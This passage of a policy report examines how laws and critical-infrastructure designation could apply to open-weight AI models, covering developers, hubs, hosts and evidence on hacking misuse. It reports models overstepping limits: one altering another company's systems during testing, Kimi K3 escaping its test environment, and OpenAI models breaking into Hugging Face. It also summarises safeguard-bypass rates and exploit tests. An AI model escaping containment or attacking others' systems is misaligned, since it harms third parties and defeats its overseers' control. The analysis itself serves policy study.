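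Large companies are the open-weight developers most likely to exceed both thresholds and owe the full state duties. Meta easily exceeds the revenue threshold, and in August it planned to publish the weights of its Muse Spark 1.2 model, but the duties would apply only if Meta used more than 10^26 operations to train that model or another one. New York's law could also cover a Chinese developer, because it extends to models that operate in the state, but enforcing it against a company with no American office would be difficult.

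California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions. For now, California encourages but does not require reports of incidents involving smaller models.

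Lowering the computing threshold would cover more open-weight models, but also many harmless ones. Testing models for dangerous abilities would measure the risk more directly, although a developer would not know whether the law covered it until it had trained and tested the model. California's law directs the department to favour definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. A computing threshold is easy for developers to apply early but harder for outsiders to verify, since they usually have to estimate how much computing was used.

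### The June order and the exclusion of open weights

President Trump chose a voluntary approach at the federal level. His order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

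The order helps critical infrastructure operators more directly than it helps developers. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) describes a clearinghouse in which AI companies and operators would cooperate to find and fix software flaws. CISA is also to help operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The water utility in the example might therefore gain access to a powerful model for finding weaknesses in its systems, whether or not the government designated AI as critical infrastructure.

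On 4 August officials showed companies the resulting framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released. The next day Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering adding open-weight models later. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

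Some open-weight developers are unhappy about being excluded from the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Smaller and open-source laboratories told Fortune (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026) that they worried the framework would entrench closed models. A developer outside the framework avoids the delay of a review but has no say in the criteria.

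#### The case for leaving them out

Open models give startups and researchers an alternative to a few large companies. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the administration fears a closed-AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy adds that a voluntary programme was never suited to Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, whose developers have little reason to seek Washington's goodwill. The administration has considered separate measures for those models, including requiring American companies that host them to accept liability for security breaches.

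Supporters of the exclusion also argue that a review would be pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards from published weights, in some cases within minutes, so criminals would use a different version from the one the government tested. They add that if a model failed its review, a ban would stop law-abiding Americans from downloading it but wouldn't stop people abroad from sharing it.

#### The case for including them

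MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a model's risks do not disappear when its developer publishes the weights. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during testing, and Meta then planned to publish the weights of a newer version. Under the framework, the published version could avoid a review that would apply to the closed one. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, also escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

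MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This is only partly convincing, because the owner of a closed model can close an abuser's account. A better reply is that reviewers could test an open-weight model with its safeguards removed to learn what criminals could do with it. The ease of removing safeguards would then be a reason for the test. MacCarthy also doubts that a ban would be useless, because most people get weights through hubs and cloud companies that US law can reach.

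The case for including open-weight models in the review seems stronger for the few that approach the best closed models in hacking ability. A thirty-day review delays the developer somewhat, but it is the last chance to correct the model or hold it back. Reviewers would probably learn little from a model well behind the frontier that they did not already know from testing stronger ones. A voluntary review would still miss developers who refused to take part.

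### Harm done by a model and harm done to an asset

AI laws and infrastructure laws can put duties on different parties to the same event. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, a finished CIRCIA rule would probably have required Hugging Face, as the victim, to report the intrusion. A duty on OpenAI, whose systems were the source of the attack, would more naturally come from an AI law. But New York's law would probably not have covered the break-in unless it had caused a death, an injury or enormous damage, or the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a much greater catastrophic risk.

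EU law is broader. The AI Act counts an incident or malfunction of an AI system as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice sets a two-day deadline for a first report on a disruption of infrastructure, compared with 72 hours under CIRCIA. The EU therefore already requires some developers to report when their models damage infrastructure, without treating the models as infrastructure.

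The table applies the rules to the example release. Its answers are inferences, and they assume that the developer's model is above each threshold and that the CIRCIA rule covers the developer and the hospital.

| Event | Proposed CIRCIA rule | EU AI Act | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights before release, and nobody is hurt | Developer reports | Disputed, because the model is not yet on the market | No report |
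| Someone finds a backdoor that an intruder planted but nobody has used | Developer reports | Probably no report until it causes harm | No report |
| A criminal uses a private copy to shut down a hospital | Hospital reports | Developer reports if it learns that the model led to the harm | Probably no report, because a person directed the attack |
| The model gives expert help with a biological weapon that kills 60 people | No report | Developer reports if it learns of the link | Developer reports if it learns of the link |
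| A hobbyist posts a version without safeguards | No report | No report | No report |

CIRCIA covers the theft and the planted backdoor best because it applies even if no one has been hurt. The AI laws can cover a published model's effects on other people, but only if the developer learns of them, usually from the police, a victim or the news.

### What designation would add for the example release

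#### Duties it would duplicate

If the model in the example exceeded the EU threshold, the developer would already have to secure its training systems against theft and tampering. An American standard for designated companies would cover the same systems. The developer could also have to file several reports on one intrusion, because the duties in New York's law are "cumulative" with those under other laws.

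Both states allow officials to accept a federal reporting regime in place of their own if the federal rules are at least as strict about critical safety incidents and aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. CIRCIA probably does not qualify because it deals with attacks on computer systems in general. A designated developer would therefore probably have to report to CISA and the states separately, unless CISA wrote additional rules for AI.

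#### Gaps it would fill

Designation would add the most new duties for a developer below the AI laws' thresholds. If the example model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train, neither state law would require the developer to protect the weights before release or to report that an intruder had altered them. If CIRCIA did not already cover the company, a rule for designated AI developers could require it to report the tampering, and a security standard could require it to protect the weights. Both requirements would apply before publication, and neither would need a computing threshold.

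The main gap in American law on open-weight models is that no federal rule requires developers to test for dangerous abilities before publishing a model. Designation would not add this requirement, which would take a law like the EU's. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026) found in September that the federal framework also had no public standard for reporting AI incidents. CIRCIA would only partly make up for that, because it does not cover most of what AI companies' models do to others.

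#### Conflicts it could create

Infrastructure law is meant to keep services running, while the AI Act lets the European Commission order a model off the market. Suppose the water utility were European and its software depended on the example model. If the Commission ordered the developer to withdraw the model as dangerous, the utility would still have to supply water, and its software supplier might need months to test a replacement. Designating the model as critical would strengthen the argument for leaving it in use. Regulators could reduce the conflict by treating the water service as critical and requiring the utility to be able to keep operating if any one model became unavailable.

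Confidentiality is a smaller problem. Sector partnerships encourage companies to share weaknesses privately, while AI laws require them to publish information about their models. California and New York let developers redact details to protect cybersecurity or national security if they explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. A developer could tell CISA about a suspected backdoor in confidence and still publish the required report, but it could not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk while it investigated.

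Compulsory testing before release would also conflict with the policy in the June order. The order's sentence on licensing limits only the powers granted in its own section, so it would not stop Congress from requiring such testing. The president could designate AI as critical infrastructure without contradicting the order, as long as the new duties did not require developers to get the government's permission to publish.

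## Who could be made to carry the duties

The drafters of nearly every regime so far assumed the duties would fall on an organisation that controls a running system and that officials can reach. A pipeline company, for example, can close a valve and has an office that inspectors can visit. The EU's product and AI laws go further by holding a company responsible for software that runs on other people's computers, but EU lawmakers still relied on that company being able to send out a fix or withdraw the product.

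The table compares the regimes. The last column is inference about what would remain if officials applied each one to an open-weight model.

| Regime | Who has the duty | What triggers it | What remains after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election systems (US) | Nobody, since offices may refuse help | A request for help | Warnings and services for those who take part |
| CIRCIA, proposed rule (US) | Organisations in a critical sector that are large or do something on CISA's list | A serious incident affecting their own systems, or a ransom payment | Reports of attacks on the developer's servers, but not on other people's copies |
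| Grid and pipeline standards (US) | Companies that run the equipment | Running equipment that regulators consider important | Protection of the developer's signing key and hub account |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Data centres, managed service providers and named critical suppliers, among others | Size, or a regulator's decision | Duties on companies that run the model for others |
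| DORA (EU) | Critical technology suppliers to the financial sector | A decision by the supervisors | The same |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Manufacturers, with lighter duties for stewards | Putting a product on the EU market, or supporting free software | Support for products that contain the model |
| AI Act (EU) | Developers of general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market | Documentation and incident reports, but little control of risk |
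| SB 53 and RAISE Act (US states) | Developers of frontier models | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Reports of incidents the developer learns about |

Once a model's weights are published, most duties to control the file lapse, but the machines that run the model must still be protected. Publishing the weights also divides the operator's job among companies that may never have dealt with one another.

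### The developer

Before release, the developer controls the training data, the training process and the files. Afterwards it controls only its own systems, its account on the hub and its signing key. It can see attacks on its own network, a download count and whatever users choose to tell it. It could therefore meet duties to secure and test the model before release, and to keep a contact point afterwards for people who find flaws. The drafters of the EU's code of practice took a similar approach. According to Özcan and colleagues, the drafters recognised how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release, so they emphasised earlier safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on a model.

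A licence could restore some of the lost contact. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a clause in the licence for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, that requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. The purpose is presumably commercial, but the developer also learns from such an agreement who its largest hosts are. The developer of the example release could use one to require its ten inference providers to replace a flawed version within a fixed number of days. The clause would not help with private copies, and a developer that chose a standard permissive licence would have no such agreement.

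### The model hub

A model hub controls the files on its servers and the accounts that upload them. It can see who posted a model and, if it requires a login, who downloaded it. In many ways it is the party most like a conventional operator, because it runs a service that could be interrupted. It could meet duties to scan uploads for malicious code, check signatures, protect developers' accounts, remove tampered copies and warn known downloaders.

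Vouching for how each model behaves would be much harder. An hour of automated testing for each of the 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face would occupy 23 machines for a year, or more if the largest models needed several machines each. A hub could perhaps afford that, but staff would still have to judge the results, and the tests could miss hidden triggers. A more sensible rule would require close checks of only the most downloaded models and basic scans of the rest.

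### The inference provider

An inference provider chooses which version of a model it runs and which customers may use it. It can also see their requests, unless it has designed its service to prevent this. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often best positioned to act on misuse and security threats.

A host can cut off access to the models it runs. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Any of the ten providers could switch off the example model just as quickly on its own servers, but its customers could go elsewhere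 or download the weights.

Besides reporting attacks and withdrawing flawed versions, providers could be required to keep enough records to help an investigation. Record-keeping would be the most contentious duty, because some businesses choose a provider for its promise not to store their requests. It is also unclear how far export law applies to such services. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as unsettled whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. Ordinary security standards for servers on a country's own territory would avoid that question.

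### The deployer

The deployer decides what the model is connected to and what it may do without a person's approval. The deployer can also see how the model behaves in daily use, and may be the only party that knows a water supply depends on it. It could record the exact version, check the file's signature, test the model on its own tasks and practise working without it. These duties would still apply if the developer went bankrupt or had never been subject to the law.

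Many deployers are too small to do all this well. In the example release, the utility would have to rely on its software supplier for the technical checks, so a regulator could require the supplier to pass on the results. Companies may need some of these records anyway. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* tells compliance staff that checking a model's origin is becoming part of due diligence, and that obligations now differ between jurisdictions.

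### Makers of fine-tuned versions

In June 2026 the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Lawfare. If an American utility used Rio's model and someone found a phrase that made it misbehave, investigators could try the same phrase on the original Qwen model. If it worked there too, the flaw probably came from Alibaba's training. If it didn't, the city's changes probably introduced the flaw. This test takes little effort, but it requires a known phrase and a copy of the right original. If different people had altered a model five or six times, investigators might struggle to find every earlier version.

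Most people who alter models could reasonably be asked only to name the model they started from and describe what they changed. The hub could make this a condition of uploading. Someone with bad intentions would lie, but most people who post fine-tuned versions have no reason to. A company that sells the altered model or uses it in an essential service should have heavier duties, as manufacturers already do under the Cyber Resilience Act.

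### Universities and volunteers

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) lists Meta, Google and two non-profits, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, among the developers that have published weights. It counts wider participation by groups with fewer resources as a benefit of openness.

A university can take on duties, but the doctoral student who trained the model may leave within a year with the only password to the hub account. Requiring the university to own the account and the signing key would be a useful minimum. A group of volunteers may not be a legal entity, so a regulator would have to pursue individuals, many of whom would probably stop publishing or start using false names. Public money for testing and secure storage, like Germany's support for open-source maintainers, would probably achieve more than fines.

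### Developers that close down and models without support

If the 300-person developer went bankrupt, the copies would keep working, but nobody would be there to receive a warning or retrain the model. The Cyber Resilience Act partly addresses this problem by requiring a manufacturer that is closing and can no longer comply to tell the authorities beforehand and, as far as possible, its users. The same rule would suit open-weight developers, who could post the notice on the hub.

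Bankruptcy also creates a security risk, because a buyer could acquire the developer's hub account and signing key along with its other assets and use them to post a doctored update. A hub could freeze the account when the developer shuts down, which would keep existing files available but block new uploads.

Someone else might be able to repair the model if the developer had left its training data and code with a trusted third party. Businesses already use this kind of escrow for important software. Nuclear operators in the United States must show that they will have the money to decommission their plants, which is a precedent for requiring developers to prepare for closure. Escrow would be expensive for very large datasets, and copyright or privacy law might prevent the third party from using some of the material.

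AI companies replace their models every few months, while a utility may keep its software for ten years or more, so it could end up using a model its developer no longer supports. A developer could reasonably have to state, at release, how long it will respond to reports of flaws. The hub hosting the model could then mark it as unsupported after that date. Anyone using the model in critical infrastructure would have to replace it, pay someone else to test it or explain why it was still safe. Other users, such as a student experimenting on a laptop, would not have to do anything.

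### Developers outside the country

The strongest open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies, and designation by another country could require little of them directly. The United States could invite Moonshot to join a sector council, but it could hardly enforce a CIRCIA subpoena against a company with no American office. The Trump administration has reportedly considered putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts trade with companies that officials consider a security risk. That might hurt Moonshot, whose income from paid access to its models has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3, but it wouldn't make the company report a break-in or protect its training data.

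The EU has a stronger formal claim under the AI Act, which also covers foreign developers. It can fine a developer that sells services in Europe, but a company that only posts free files might ignore a fine. Britain's power to name critical suppliers would probably not reach such a company either, unless the new AI clause covers it.

#### Domestic hubs, hosts and buyers

Duties would probably shift to domestic companies. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that export controls are based on the assumption that an item moves from one jurisdiction to another, and that open-weight models have so far escaped licensing because nobody can contain them after publication. Khawam thinks such controls can still work, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

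Hubs and cloud companies are the most obvious candidates, since US law can reach the largest of them. Hugging Face (2024) described itself as based in both the United States and France, so American and European regulators could each make demands of it. MacCarthy sees the real gap offshore, where US law can't easily reach facilities, companies or customers. Alibaba, for instance, already runs its own hub, ModelScope.

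The administration has considered making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, but that could require more than these companies can do. Hosts can scan a model, test it and withdraw it after a warning, but they can't learn how a foreign developer collected its training data. If a host were liable for every hidden flaw, its safest choice would be to drop the models. A duty to carry out specified tests and act on warnings would be fairer, and it could apply to American models as well.

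Governments could also regulate the use of foreign models through their purchasing. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful, and says every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchases. A law of December 2025, for example, gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Governments could similarly require utilities that receive federal money to record which models they use. Acting early may save money. Sharma reports that Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural telephone networks, but the approved costs rose to $4.98 billion and the work was still unfinished six years later. Replacing a model should be much easier than replacing a radio mast, unless the operator has built its other systems around the model.

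#### What Beijing could require

The Chinese government can regulate Chinese developers before they publish. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and, from that day, required companies to register certain transfers abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft offers simpler licences for open-source exports and excludes technology that is already public. One stated aim is to prevent the misuse of AI that can write malicious software and threaten critical infrastructure.

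According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration and could release models openly abroad. The account also said that the rules would ban the export of large models trained on what China classifies as "core data". In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open weights. Months earlier, the commerce ministry had discussed options up to a ban on public release with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

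These controls serve China's own security, so Beijing would have little reason to require the tests that an American water utility might want. Some cooperation may still be possible. In September the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI. American officials could use these to ask about a suspected backdoor in a Chinese model, but they couldn't be sure of an honest answer if the backdoor was deliberate. MacCarthy suggests making access to the American market conditional on safety requirements for every model, which would give Washington bargaining power.

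### The burden on small developers

The cost of compliance depends on which duties lawmakers choose. TSA's proposed rule would cost an average of $730,000 a year, which is about $2,400 per employee at a 300-person company but $73,000 per person at a ten-person laboratory. FERC's latest rules for low-impact grid systems would cost a small organisation about $34,000 over three years. The difference might be negligible for a large company, but the laboratory could probably afford only the FERC rules.

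Just Security warns that export controls on open models would force developers to verify their users, which would destroy the core of open access. This is a good argument against requiring developers to identify everyone who downloads a model, but it doesn't apply to duties they can complete before anyone downloads it. A small developer can protect its training data and sign its files without identifying its users. Regulators could also publish free testing tools and a standard security checklist so that each developer wouldn't need its own compliance department.

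### The incentive to keep weights closed

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones at home and leave other countries to lead in open models. This could easily happen if publishing a model's weights triggered the duties, because a developer could avoid them by selling access instead. The duties would be better tied to a model's abilities or to the services that depend on it. A closed developer would then owe the same duties before release and probably more afterwards, since it also runs the model and can see how customers use it.

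Some companies on both sides of the debate seem to accept part of this. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and wanted safety testing for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in the question because it sells access to closed models. So do many of the companies behind Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July industry letter that defends open models by comparing them to open-source software. According to noze's *Open weights and American AI leadership*, the letter concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, and it proposes rigorous testing and protections tied to demonstrated harm.

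Even with equal duties, a developer's lawyers might still advise against releasing weights because the company could never take them back. Lawmakers could reduce this concern by protecting a developer that had met its duties from liability for changes that others later made to the model. The protection shouldn't cover flaws that the developer knew about and concealed.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

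Developers in the United States could argue that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. Their best precedent is *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption software, in which a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers who publish weights are also sharing the results of an experiment with other researchers. But people can read source code, whereas almost nobody learns anything by reading billions of numbers. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A court could likewise accept that weights can be speech but uphold restrictions aimed at what they do.

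Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that lawmakers should build First Amendment protections into any licensing system. That seems prudent, because a court might otherwise strike down the system years after companies had reorganised their work around it.

Most duties that usually accompany designation don't raise a free-speech problem. A rule that requires a developer to guard its servers or report an intrusion doesn't limit what it can publish. A required statement about a model's origin raises more of a concern because it compels speech, but American courts have generally been more tolerant of rules that make businesses disclose plain facts about their products. The conflict is greatest when an official can forbid a release or order a hub to delete a model. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965),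 the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films before screening only if the censor had to justify a ban, could delay the film only briefly and had to get a prompt decision from a court. A licensing law for weights could include the same safeguards, but judges would have to assess technical evidence about a model's dangers quickly, and some of that evidence might be classified.

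## Whether designation would raise or lower misuse

Most infrastructure duties don't concern misuse, but they could still affect how much of it occurs. They might lead a developer to hold back a dangerous model, or help potential victims defend themselves. They might also make a model more popular, including among criminals. There is no designated model to study, so any estimate has to rest on tests of the models, reports of real attacks and the experience of other sectors. Most of the recent evidence is about hacking.

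### How good open-weight models are at hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested the models on 70 short hacking tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

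The institute also tested whether models could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The simulated network has no defenders watching for attacks, so a model that succeeds there could still fail against a well-defended company. But the researchers made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, and they think their results slightly understate what those models can do.

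Other testers have found somewhat longer gaps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models in general ability, which covers more than hacking. Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

In July the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the best closed models:

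| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the 32-step attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attacks completed in ten attempts | None reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
| Browser flaws, out of 41, that the model turned into full control of the target program | Not reported | 0 | 20 on average |

The gap has changed little since then, but open-weight models have become more capable. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model, whose weights were released in November, matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. By then, the best closed models were more capable. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported that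 two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened network with no deliberately planted attack route.

Success on a simulated network doesn't prove that a model can attack real software, so Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes Firefox's security fixes before they reach users, and the model used those fixes to work out how to attack people who didn't have them yet. It compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, with up to 48 hours for each, and each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole project cost more than $100,000, including building a realistic test environment, so a criminal starting from nothing would probably need more than $1,000. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about the same total spending.

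### How well the safeguards hold

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and companies that run models can screen requests and watch for abuse. Refusals barely slowed the British testers. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test either.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, a competitor. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the technique, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but the finding about GLM-5.3 fits the experience of Ament and colleagues, who presented their Firefox project as a security exercise and met no refusals from any company that ran the model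 for them, including Z.ai.

Better training against manipulation would help only up to a point. CAISI found in July that GLM-5.2 was potentially harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who run a model themselves can get round its safeguards however robust they are. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that people also break through the safeguards of closed models, but that the models' owners can then repair them for everyone.

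### Biology

The evidence on biological misuse is thinner. The Next Web cites tests by the non-profit SaferAI that placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models in biology and hacking. The model refused none of the tasks on offensive hacking or on biology with uses in both research and weapons. In CAISI's tests, it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. MacCarthy describes an experiment in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make a virus, and the model answered.

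A model's answer may be wrong, and a person with correct instructions still needs materials and laboratory skill. None of these sources reports a biological attack that used an open-weight model. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 against treating the absence of a catastrophe as proof of safety, because evidence might come too late to act on.

### Attacks that used AI

Investigators have tied at least one real attack to an open-weight model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG that used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Coder to write commands for searching infected computers. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's online service rather than a private copy. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were commenting on how easily they could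 get a newer model, GLM-5.2, to help them.

Attackers have also used closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic closed their accounts.

In many cases the public doesn't know whether the attackers used an open-weight or a closed model, and labels such as "AI-powered" could refer to either. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) described an AI system that attacked known flaws without human input. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reported the theft of passwords and similar secrets from more than 400 organisations.

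The best-described recent case is an attack on an internet provider that Microsoft analysed in December. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the attackers used CyberStrikeAI, a free tool that uses AI to test computer systems for weaknesses. They were reading subscribers' records about seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered, and took over three more servers within 13 minutes. Microsoft named the tool but not the model behind it, and could not tell how much of the work the AI had done. It described the techniques as largely familiar, but the operation stood out for its speed and for the way it kept trying new accounts and routes after each failure.

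CyberStrikeAI's owner withdrew the free version in November because criminals were abusing it. Over roughly the same period, the attackers replaced it on their own server with a modified version of another tool. They had little trouble switching, but they may have done so before the withdrawal, so the case doesn't prove that withdrawing a tool merely moves the abuse elsewhere.

### What open weights add

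Open-weight models should be compared with whatever a criminal would use without them. A criminal who wants the most capable model would choose a closed one, but would have to get past its safeguards and risk losing the account. The institutes had to switch off those safeguards to measure what the American models could do, so the figures in the table overstate what an ordinary customer could get from them. An open-weight model is weaker but more dependable for a criminal, because nobody else can see the requests sent to a private copy or cut off access to it.

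Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI calculated that one attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but a criminal could make about seventy attempts with it for the cost of one with a closed model.

It is unclear how much extra harm this has caused. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who defends open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking ability. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 was about as capable and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release.

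Lambert revisited this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), after a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October. He largely stood by it but admitted to being nervous, and conceded that "fine" might understate the turbulence and expense ahead. His point about the Firefox experiment also applies to most test results. Finding a way into a browser is only one stage of a crime, since the attacker still has to get victims to visit a website and then use what the site steals.

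### What people conclude from this

In 2024 the US agency NTIA found too little evidence either to restrict open model weights then or to rule out restrictions later. Its *Recommendations* focused on marginal risk, meaning the danger that published weights add to what people can already do by other means. The agency recommended monitoring, with warning signs and thresholds set in advance, so that officials could act when a model crossed one. Possible responses included licensing certain models before release and ordering hosting platforms not to offer restricted weights, though NTIA thought such measures would depend heavily on other countries taking a similar line. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

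NTIA's advice that officials track the "policymaking runway" remains useful. The runway is the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it, and restrictions work best during that period. For hacking, the runway now seems to be roughly four to seven months.

Microsoft and the other signers of the industry letter of 24 July 2026 argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many outside researchers can find and repair weaknesses that one company would miss. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want governments to fund computing power and shared datasets and to avoid premature restrictions, which they say could drive innovation abroad. The letter followed the release of Kimi K3, which alarmed American companies by coming close to the best US models at much lower cost. According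 to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI also signed, and Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not.

The Next Web reports that Hugging Face has used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, which is some evidence for the point about defenders. But a hospital can benefit from such a model only if someone there has the time and skill to use it, and a criminal needs to find only one hospital where nobody does.

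Dario Amodei answered the letter in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July. He opposes banning open-weight models, partly because a ban on American businesses would not affect criminals. He agrees that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but doubts that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, because a capable model might let someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. He wants compulsory safety testing, with an exemption for weaker models from startups and universities. He says the testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree because it is also exposed to biological attack.

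Other critics would go further and let the government stop a release. MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail their assessment. He compares this to gun control, which has improved public safety in many countries even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison is imperfect, since guns can't be copied the way model files can, but a ban might still deter casual abusers who don't know where to find a banned model. Özcan and colleagues propose a graded system in which developers would need more evidence of safety before publishing the weights of potentially more dangerous models.

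The letter's signatories and Amodei disagree about whether a widely available model helps defenders more than attackers. The effect of designation on misuse depends partly on the answer, though neither the letter nor Amodei's statement mentions designation.

### How designation could reduce misuse

#### Testing before release

Testing reduces misuse only if someone acts on the result. The British and American institutes published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before the planned release of the weights, and Moonshot went ahead anyway. A lead agency for a designated AI sector could offer more such tests, but developers could ignore the results, just as most local election offices did not use CISA's scans.

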